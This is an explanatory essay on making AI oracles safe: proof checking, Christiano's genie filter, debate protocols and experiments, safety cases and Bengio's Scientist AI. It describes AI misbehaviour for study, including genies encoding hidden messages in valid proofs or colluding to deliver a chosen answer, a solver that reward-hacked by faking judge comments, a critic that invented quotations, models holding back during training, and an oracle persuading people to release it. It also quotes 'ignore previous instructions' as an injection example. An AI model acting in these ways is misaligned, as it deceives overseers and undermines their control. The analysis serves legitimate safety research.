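Proofs about software are closer to what an oracle's operators would want, because people run software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project.

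OSS-Fuzz runs programs on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. This method misses rare faults. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports several bugs that testers had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

Claude turned the existing tests, which tried many inputs, into specifications that covered every input meeting certain conditions. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points (the places where other software calls a library), and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and proved the corrected version.

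Each proof covers only the properties and inputs it states, under its stated assumptions. All the proofs use a simplified model of the Linux operating system and concern programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. Most laptops and phones have other processors, which run different machine code that the proofs don't cover. People who own these devices still benefit when developers adopt the corrections.

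A program can also meet its specification and still be useless or harmful. An image decoder that flipped every X-ray left to right would satisfy a specification that only ruled out crashes. Because Claude based the specifications on existing tests, they probably reflect the faults that earlier programmers thought to look for. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, observes that people must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

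FlashProve, another Anthropic prototype, produces a proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, and the proof is valid even if the reply is false. An oracle's operators could use something like it to confirm that the system they tested is the one that answered, and that nobody altered the reply on the way. The proof for a 1,024-token reply is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers don't promise that their paper, their Lean protocol and the code that runs all match.

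### Choosing among correct answers

An answer with a valid proof may still be dangerous, even if the checker is sound, the axioms are standard and the specification is exactly what people wanted. Many answers may meet the specification, and the oracle may pick one for its effect on the reader. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010).

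He imagined a brilliant genie that hates humanity and sits in a bottle. It can communicate only through a filter that its owner controls. The owner can either destroy the genie or release it into a world where it can't reach humans. The genie wants this release more than anything, including humanity's destruction. The owner can also summon as many new genies as needed.

A program can check some kinds of answers, such as proofs of theorems, so a filter could pass only valid proofs. Christiano saw that this isn't enough, because a valid proof could also carry a threat or a trick in its wording. Wherever either of two steps would work, the genie could encode one bit of a message in its choice between them.

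Suppose, for example, that an answer is a string of ones and zeros, and only 010, 101 and 110 pass the check. A genie that picks freely among the three has log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of choice. If people will accept only the first passing answer in numerical order, the genie has to send 010. That rule is hard to enforce when only the genie can find the answers.

Christiano's solution was to ask many genies yes-or-no questions. The first has to find a passing answer of length 1, the next one of length 2, and so on until a genie succeeds. Later genies have to find answers of that length that start with particular digits. The filter checks each genie's answer and shows people only "yes" or "no". It always shows the result after exactly ten minutes, so that the genie can't send signals through its timing. The genie is released if the result is "yes" and destroyed if it is "no".

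A genie can't get a "yes" without a valid answer. It can cheat only by holding back an answer it has found, and then the owner destroys the genie. If each genie wants release more than anything else, it will do its best, and people will get the shortest answer the genies can find, or the first in order if several are equally short. The table shows how this works in the small example, and how it fails if the genies want people to receive 110.

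| Step | Every genie does its best | The genies want to deliver 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length 1? No | Length 1? No |
| 2 | Length 2? No | Length 2? No |
| 3 | Length 3? Yes | Length 3? Yes |
| 4 | Starts with 0? Yes | Starts with 0? No (holds back 010) |
| 5 | Starts with 00? No | Starts with 10? No (holds back 101) |
| 6 | Is it 010? Yes | Is it 110? Yes |

This search takes up to two questions for each digit of the answer, which is too many for a long proof. Christiano also described a version that would extract a trillion-digit proof with about 80 questions. People first find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the possible range, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. They then add random conditions that each rule out about half of the remaining proofs, and use about 40 more questions to find how many conditions leave a single proof. The last genie can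 safely send that proof in full, because no other proof would meet all the conditions.

### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

In the right-hand column of the table, two genies give up their release so that people receive 110, and commenters argued that genies might do this. The genies don't need to communicate, because each can work out what others in its position would decide. Suppose one wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets. If 110 tricks people into building an AI that makes all three, each genie may prefer a policy of sacrifice to one of honesty.

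Christiano replied that no genie had anything to gain, since nothing the others did could make up for its destruction. He thought developers could build a suitable AI, for example one whose only goal is to have a reward button pressed before a punishment button. Other commenters doubted that the AI would keep that goal while it improved itself. They also suspected that if it took over the world, it might find a way to undo its punishment.

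He first added a note conceding that nobody could yet prove how a rational AI would behave. It might, for example, refuse a reward because it suspected it was living in a simulation. In a later note he wrote, "This scheme doesn't work at all," and credited Wei Dai and another commenter with the decisive objections.

The filter itself still works despite these objections. It can't show "yes" without a valid proof, whatever the genies want or agree on. So people who only want to know whether a theorem is true can have a checker read the proof, see only the result "proved", and delete the proof unread, so that any message in its wording reaches nobody. They can trust a "yes" as far as they trust the checker and the specification, but a "no" may mean only that the oracle didn't offer a proof.

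Setting a rule in advance for which correct answer the oracle must give also works when a program can enforce the rule without the oracle's cooperation. For example, a computer can try all 14 strings of one to three binary digits and confirm that 010 is the first to pass. Some questions need no such rule because they have only one right answer, such as the prime factors of 8,051 in increasing order. For long answers, one commenter suggested that the oracle should also prove that no shorter answer exists. The filter would check this second proof without showing it to anyone. Christiano thought that even a very intelligent AI could rarely find such a proof.

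He also warned that even if the scheme worked and took away the genie's choice, people would get a typical correct answer, which might be harmful. "Maybe almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity," he wrote. A neutral rule for choosing an answer therefore protects people only if dangerous answers are rare. If nine in ten molecules that pass the check are dangerous, the rule will probably pick a dangerous one.

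Choosing the shortest program that meets a specification may not be a neutral rule, because that program leaves out everything the specification doesn't demand. That could include safety checks a sensible programmer would have added.

### Could a program recognise every harmful answer?

If people could specify harmlessness, the filter could block every harmful answer and none of this would be necessary. In the comments on Christiano's essay, one critic argued that no filter can be secure, citing Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Christiano and others replied that this limits programs that search for proofs, but that checking an existing proof is easy.

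Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made a better argument of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). It rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether other programs will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a tester existed, somebody could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. It would run for ever if the tester predicted that it would stop, and stop if the tester predicted that it wouldn't, so either prediction would be wrong.

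Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would solve this unsolvable problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would hurt people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, opens a valve that releases poison gas.
3. If running T in isolation hurts nobody, the new program hurts people exactly when T stops.
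4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no program can do this for every T and I, Harm can't exist.

The argument is correct, but it rules out only a test that gives the right verdict on every program. A filter can refuse any program it can't judge. For example, it could pass only programs in which every loop has a fixed limit, because those always stop. It would refuse some harmless programs, which is a real drawback, but every program it passed would stop. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are possible for a similar reason. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will crash, but people write particular programs in ways that make them predictable, and a proof about one program needs to work only for that program.

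The filter could also reject any answer that doesn't come with a proof that it is harmless. The oracle would do the hard work of finding the proof, and the filter would only have to check it. This still requires a specification of harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues took for granted when they supposed that Harm existed.

The theorem does not apply to an oracle that can only choose from a short list of approved answers. If the list has 32 answers, a complete test for harm is a table with 32 entries, which people can fill in before they ask. The theorem also does not apply when answers have a fixed maximum length, because the number of possible texts is finite, but in practice no one could fill in a table of every 300-word text.

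### Proofs about a model of the world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more practical use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the outputs will have only acceptable effects, provided the world model is right.

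Suppose an oracle designs a program for an insulin pump. The safety specification requires that a patient's blood sugar never falls below 70. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers it by at most 40, and nothing else lowers it. If the current level is g, the program gives a dose d of at most

(g − 70)/40.

The level after the dose is then at least g − 40d, which is never below 70. This is a complete proof for every starting level from 70 upwards.

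Now suppose the patient has just been running, and each unit lowers the level by 60. If the level starts at 150, the program may give two units, and the level falls to 30, which is life-threatening. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model left out exercise. These figures are invented and real pumps are more cautious, but any proof of this type is only as reliable as its model.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this and suggest models that include their own uncertainty. A proof could then show that the probability of harm stays below some limit across a range of possible worlds. For the pump, doctors could add to the large body of research on insulin by measuring how the body responds to it after exercise, then widen the range from 40 to 60 or more and prove the program safe again.

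Most oracles give their answers to people, so the world model would have to include the readers. Nobody has an equation for how a chemist responds to a report. Trials like Google DeepMind's can show how much an answer influences the average reader, but a proof needs a limit that holds for the particular chemist who reads the report, even when that chemist is tired or grieving.

A model of readers good enough to prove that an answer won't manipulate anyone would be dangerous, because it could also find the answer that manipulates them most effectively. Hackenburg and colleagues used a crude model of readers to pick more persuasive replies. If people asked the oracle to write the model, they would have to check every assumption in it as carefully as an added axiom.

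The approach therefore suits answers that go straight into a machine, like the pump program. Nobody has to read the program's code, so its wording can't persuade anyone, and the world model needs to cover only the pump and the patient's body. When people have to read the answer, the operators could avoid modeling them by trying to prove that the answer is harmless whatever its readers do with it, but very few useful answers would pass. Even a correct recipe for a cancer drug can kill someone if a chemist skips a purification step or a nurse gives ten times the dose.

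## Two AIs arguing before a judge: debate

Most questions people would ask an oracle have no exact specification, so no proof checker can judge the answers. If the answers are long or technical, a person may not be able to judge them either. The operators could ask a second AI to look for mistakes, but they would then have to decide which AI to believe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having the two AIs argue in front of a human judge.

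Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to explain what is wrong with the other's answer, whereas comparing separate oracles shows only whether they agree.

Debate is mainly a way to train an AI. Developers run many debates, often with one model playing both sides, and reinforce whatever wins. Operators can later use the model's opening answer without holding a debate, because false openings should have lost during training. This relies on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where that claim is false, the training could teach the model to lie well.

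### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six, but Alice says seven. In a method that Irving and colleagues describe for counting problems, Alice has to split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges it. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

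| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's claims about the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of claims adds up, and then notice that 15 is 3 × 5. A lie about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 splits to expose, and the judge would still test only one number. But Bob has to know which half is wrong at each split.

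Irving and colleagues connect this to a general theorem. Let H be the judge, modelled as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI supplies evidence and H checks it, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The dinner-guest problem, 3-SAT, is one of them. When two AIs take turns, the answer to a question q is yes if

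∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts her case. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and playing Go perfectly with a limited number of moves.

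The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best statement. It also assumes that the judge is a program that applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It suggests that a weak judge need not limit which questions strong debaters can answer, but it can't show whether people are good enough judges.

The halving method also fails for random processes. If the debate is about a simulated epidemic, Alice could choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible even though the epidemic's course as a whole is extremely unlikely.

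### Do judges decide better after a debate?

Irving and colleagues tested debate in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two AIs chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest AI won 88.9% of the time. Both AIs could see the whole image, which stood in for greater intelligence.

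Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as the central claim predicts.

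Usually, though, an oracle's readers can see the whole answer and still can't tell whether it is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this problem by adding tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer to argue for, but that is an easy baseline to beat because a lying consultant faces no opposition. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the benefits of debate as weak or absent when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

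Elasky and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed its own solution and argued for it, either alone or against a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 with three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference with the other two pairs.

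The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A superhuman critic would probably meet the first condition. The second depends on the judge and on whether the claims can be checked. A judge can test a counterexample to a program, but would find it harder to test the claim that a drug might harm the liver in ten years. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

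A debate may have to overcome an opinion that a human judge already holds. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge they tested, in one case by 19 percentage points. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The table shows how often judges chose the correct statement out of two.

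| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people after a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People judged more accurately after a debate, but the debate and consultancy groups differed in accuracy at the start. Afterwards, the debate group was only about nine percentage points ahead, and with about 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. People who judged alone were still wrong more than 40% of the time after hearing both sides. The smallest AI judge was right on nearly three-quarters of the questions before the debates but did no better than a coin toss after them.

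A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that it kept returning to. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Only about 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely than the others to believe that side.

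The researchers had discarded tricks that didn't sway any of six AI judges, so typical uses of such tricks would probably have a smaller effect. They also found that people were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. That difference is harder to interpret because the experiment used only four stories and the same side always spoke first in each, so two of the stories may just have been easier.

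A smaller bias would still matter in training, because the model would meet it thousands of times and could learn to exploit it.

### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Google model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged its solutions. The judge did not have the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

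When the solver trained without a critic, its accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, although its reward kept rising. It had learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained this kind of trick. With debate, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

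The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

The critic behaved less well. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable. The researchers also used the right answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but that critic learned slowly.

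The results therefore only partly support the central claim. The solver gave more right answers because it had an opponent, but the opponent often won by bluffing. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, since every problem had one definite answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes instead that the AIs cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

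We also don't know how well any of this works when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which debate did better than three other oversight methods at the same gap in ability. But every method succeeded less often as the AI being overseen became stronger.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob could always tell which half contained the lie. Now suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits has no factors apart from 1 and itself. A fast test shows that it has others but doesn't identify them. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

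Bob can only guess, and Alice splits the chosen range into ten again. If just one range contains a factor each time, Bob will find the lie after five rounds in one of every 100,000 debates, on average. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It defeats the central claim because Alice can easily tell a lie that is practically impossible to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem first came up in practical experiments with debate. A false report on a drug could work in the same way if it rested on thousands of calculations and one of them was wrong.

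One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument in a form people could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest side then needs only a realistic amount of computing power, and the judge reads only a small, fixed number of sentences, even in a very long contract. But for some problems, the full argument would be far too long for any AI to write.

Prover-estimator debate avoids this by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses which claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If Alice is right, Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim.

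In the factoring example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the claim Alice picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. After another round of splitting, the error is at most 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw. Bob can't win just by doubting everything, because Alice is also rewarded for showing that Bob's probabilities for the parts contradict Bob's probability for the whole.

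Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power than the prover. To win as an honest prover, Alice must know the right answer to every smaller claim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

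Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. If an argument has 100 steps and needs every one of them, a 1% doubt about each could add up to complete doubt. Mathematical proofs depend on every step in this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument.

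When Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects even a true answer, which makes the oracle less useful but not less safe. Even with a stable argument, the honest prover may receive little reward. Its guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With five splits, that is 1/64 for ρ = 2 but only one millionth for ρ = 10, which would be a very weak training signal.

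In the proof, the computing power that Bob may need grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so Alice can make only a few claims per round. The guarantee also applies to average rewards over many questions and doesn't ensure that any particular answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier version of their main theorem, and they leave experiments with language models to future work.

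### What a safety case would need

To make a safety case, developers set out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy of the system works in a sealed data centre. Another copy is an oracle that advises the researchers and can't run code. Developers would have to defend four claims:

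1. Training has made the system play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because developers keep debating the system's answers and retraining it.
4. The setting can tolerate that many wrong answers.

The first claim requires evidence that the system isn't holding back during training. It might avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out. The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, as well as judges who make no serious systematic mistakes. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a consistent tendency to be persuaded by jargon would not.

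The fourth claim is the hardest to defend for an oracle. Retraining limits the total damage to roughly the most damage one answer can do, multiplied by the number of answers between retrainings. If a bad answer costs at most £1,000 and developers retrain after every 100 answers, they can lose at most £100,000 before retraining. But if one answer could persuade somebody to release the oracle, retraining would come too late.

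Buhl and colleagues accept that the oracle needs a separate argument here, covering persuasion, blackmail, misleading advice and people's growing dependence on it. They also point out that a debate about whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss true claims that mislead. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that AI safety cases tend to justify systems that are already built, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life.

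### Debating whether to release an answer

A debate about whether an answer is right would still catch some of the harms in the cancer drug example. If the report leaves out liver damage, Bob can win by mentioning it. If Alice presents 37 favourable findings, Bob can present the unfavourable ones. But if the recipe is correct and also shows how to make a poison, the debate would miss that harm because Bob has no error to point out.

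The operators could instead have the AIs debate whether to release the answer, and to whom. This would clearly help with self-fulfilling forecasts. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run would each be accurate if published, so the judge couldn't choose between them on accuracy. If the AIs debated which forecast to publish, the judge could choose the lower one because it would probably save the bank.

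For the poison recipe, the judge would have to hear about the danger without learning how to cause it. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could reveal only small parts of a very long answer, so that one can warn of bad consequences while most of the answer stays hidden. Bob could say that one step of the recipe also produces a poison, and show the judge only that step. But if Alice denied it, Bob might have to reveal more to win, and the judge could end up reading the most dangerous part. The operators would need a judge they could trust with that part, just as the biosecurity organisation in the DNA study checks who requests its data.

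These debates would also be harder to settle than a dispute about primes, which ends with a number that anyone can test. A dispute about safety may end with a forecast of what readers will do, and the judge can't check on the spot whether anyone would follow the recipe. Some narrower claims are testable, such as whether the drug damages liver cells in a dish, and in a good debate the AIs would focus on those.

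Bob would also have the easier task, because one serious danger is enough to block an answer, while Alice has to defend it against anything a reader might do with it. A judge who asked only whether harm was possible would block nearly all useful medical advice. False alarms would probably be common, judging by the critic that kept objecting to correct mathematics. It would be fairer to make the debaters compare the results of releasing the answer with those of withholding it, including what happens to patients who go without the drug.

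The judge would then have to decide how large a risk of poisoning is acceptable in return for curing those patients. Debaters can narrow a disagreement about the size of the risk, but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether to take it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues excludes questions that involve value judgements, but a decision to release an answer will often involve one.

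## An answerer with no stake in the outcome: the Scientist AI proposal

In a debate, each AI gains by winning over the judge. Yoshua Bengio has proposed an answerer called Scientist AI that would gain nothing from how anyone reacts to its answers. He founded the non-profit LawZero to build it, and LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the name by contrasting a scientist, who tries to understand and predict the world, with an agent, who tries to change it.

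Most research on oracles starts with a superintelligence that may already have goals, then looks for ways to contain it. Even the counterfactual oracle and the boxed myopic agent pursue a reward. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a system so that it never acquires goals.

The Scientist AI proposal traces unwanted goals to two stages of ordinary training. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people deceiving one another, seeking power and trying to stay alive. Developers then reward answers that people approve of, which can teach the model to flatter. Either stage could produce "implicit agency", behaviour that pursues a goal nobody specified and that may not show in the system's answers.

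The main component of Scientist AI, the Predictor, only estimates how probable a statement is. Separate code, called the Scaffold, selects which questions to send to the Predictor and which answers to release. Any goals the complete system needs should be in that code, where people can read them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists three uses for such a system: speeding up science, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

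### Keeping claims apart from facts

Before training, a program rewrites the training data so that each entry records something that happened. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, computation results and proved statements enter the data as facts. The method also handles sentences that are neither true nor false. For example, "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said it.

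An ordinary language model trained on thousands of advertisements learns to follow "Our product is" with "safe", because companies write that. The Predictor has to explain why the company wrote it. For every claim in the data, training requires the Predictor to consider that someone made the claim because it is true, as one possible explanation.

Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to do well as explanations because one fact can account for many records. If a drug damages the liver, that would explain a doctor's case report, a patient's complaint in another language and a laboratory result. This is plausible when the records come from independent observations, but less convincing when they were all copied from the same mistaken textbook, which would explain them just as well.

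Rewriting might also partly protect the Predictor against instructions hidden in documents. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor would receive a record that somebody wrote them, rather than a command to obey.

### From evidence to a probability

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the evidence. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of being safe, and its manufacturer says it is safe. Manufacturers say this about 95% of safe drugs and 80% of unsafe ones. The odds that the drug is safe therefore move from 1:1 to 95:80, or a probability of 54%.

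A laboratory then finds that the drug doesn't harm liver cells in a dish. If 90% of safe drugs and 30% of unsafe ones would pass this test, the result triples the odds that the drug is safe and raises the probability to 78%. The manufacturer's statement makes little difference because the manufacturer would probably have made it whether or not the drug was safe. An AI that repeated the most common claim would report that the drug is safe.

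In symbols, P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence, and Dₙ is the training data. The posterior probability of a statement y in a context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The Predictor, Q, is a neural network trained with a penalty that is zero only if its answers match Pₙ on every question. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly, because the data have too many possible explanations. A component called the Explainer therefore proposes a few relevant statements, such as "this drug blocks a liver enzyme". The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities. People can inspect these statements to see what an answer relied on.

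Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the available computing power, not on the answer's effects. An honest answer can still be wrong. They prove that with enough training, the Predictor will very rarely be confident where the posterior is not. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior, and the main difficulty is ensuring that they do.

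### Training that ignores consequences

Developers fix the training data before a training run begins, and nothing that happens after people read the Predictor's answers can affect that run. The rule also covers the choice between finished versions. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, lets each publish forecasts for a month, and keeps the one with the best record. A version that published self-fulfilling forecasts would have an advantage, so the developer would unintentionally select for influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to compare versions only on the fixed data, although developers can add later events to the data for a new training run.

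The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. It might correctly estimate that publishing a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run would cause one, but it would not be rewarded for causing the run.

Bengio and colleagues also express this requirement, which they call consequence-invariance, as a symmetry. Imagine a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right every minute. If the Predictor publishes any probability from 25% to 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't stop the Predictor from steering the counter. It could keep the counter near +10 by publishing 75% whenever the counter is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is right of +10.

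Now swap left and right throughout the future. The evidence gives no reason to treat the two versions differently, so if the Predictor pushes the counter right at −5, it must push it left at +5. In general,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σ is any such swap that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Steering towards +10 breaks the rule because it means pushing right at both −5 and +5. However, steering towards zero obeys the rule, so the symmetry protects against some hidden targets but not others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

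They prove that the exact posterior always obeys the rule. A partly trained Predictor will usually break it by making lopsided errors, so they require only that the training process treat mirror-image Predictors alike. They concede that this requirement would be hard to confirm from the system's answers.

The 2025 proposal suggested avoiding self-fulfilling forecasts by predicting a world in which the AI doesn't exist. In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead estimates the effect of releasing each possible forecast. A forecast q is acceptable if

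q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where do(Q̃ = q) means that the system releases q. In words, the Predictor must still agree with the forecast after allowing for people's reaction to it. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The Scaffold chooses among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as favouring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. If none qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest.

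### Treating an answer as an action

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor what the release would do. This is an output filter that judges an answer by its expected effects rather than its wording. People first specify a harmful event, H. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer, and the probability if it stays silent. The guardrail compares the two using log-odds:

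Δ = logit(probability if released) − logit(probability if silent),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). It counts a negative Δ as zero, and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, α. The invented cases below use a threshold of 0.5.

| Probability of harm if silent | Probability if released | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.30 | Withhold |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | Withhold |
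| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

Log-odds respond to relative changes when a risk is small. The guardrail therefore blocks an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to two in a million, but releases one that raises a risk from 50% to 60%. That may be reasonable for catastrophes, where even doubling a tiny risk matters, but it works badly for common harms. Bengio and colleagues also set a floor under very small probabilities to keep the log-odds finite. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, the first answer would show no increase in risk.

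This guardrail could stop answers that pass a fact-check, such as a correct recipe for a poison or an accurate forecast that would ruin a bank. But it checks only for the harm, H, that people have specified. If H covers only poisonings, the guardrail does not count patients who die because it blocked an answer describing a cancer drug. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding one is risky need a separate analysis. They leave the choice of H to people and describe it as a very difficult question about values.

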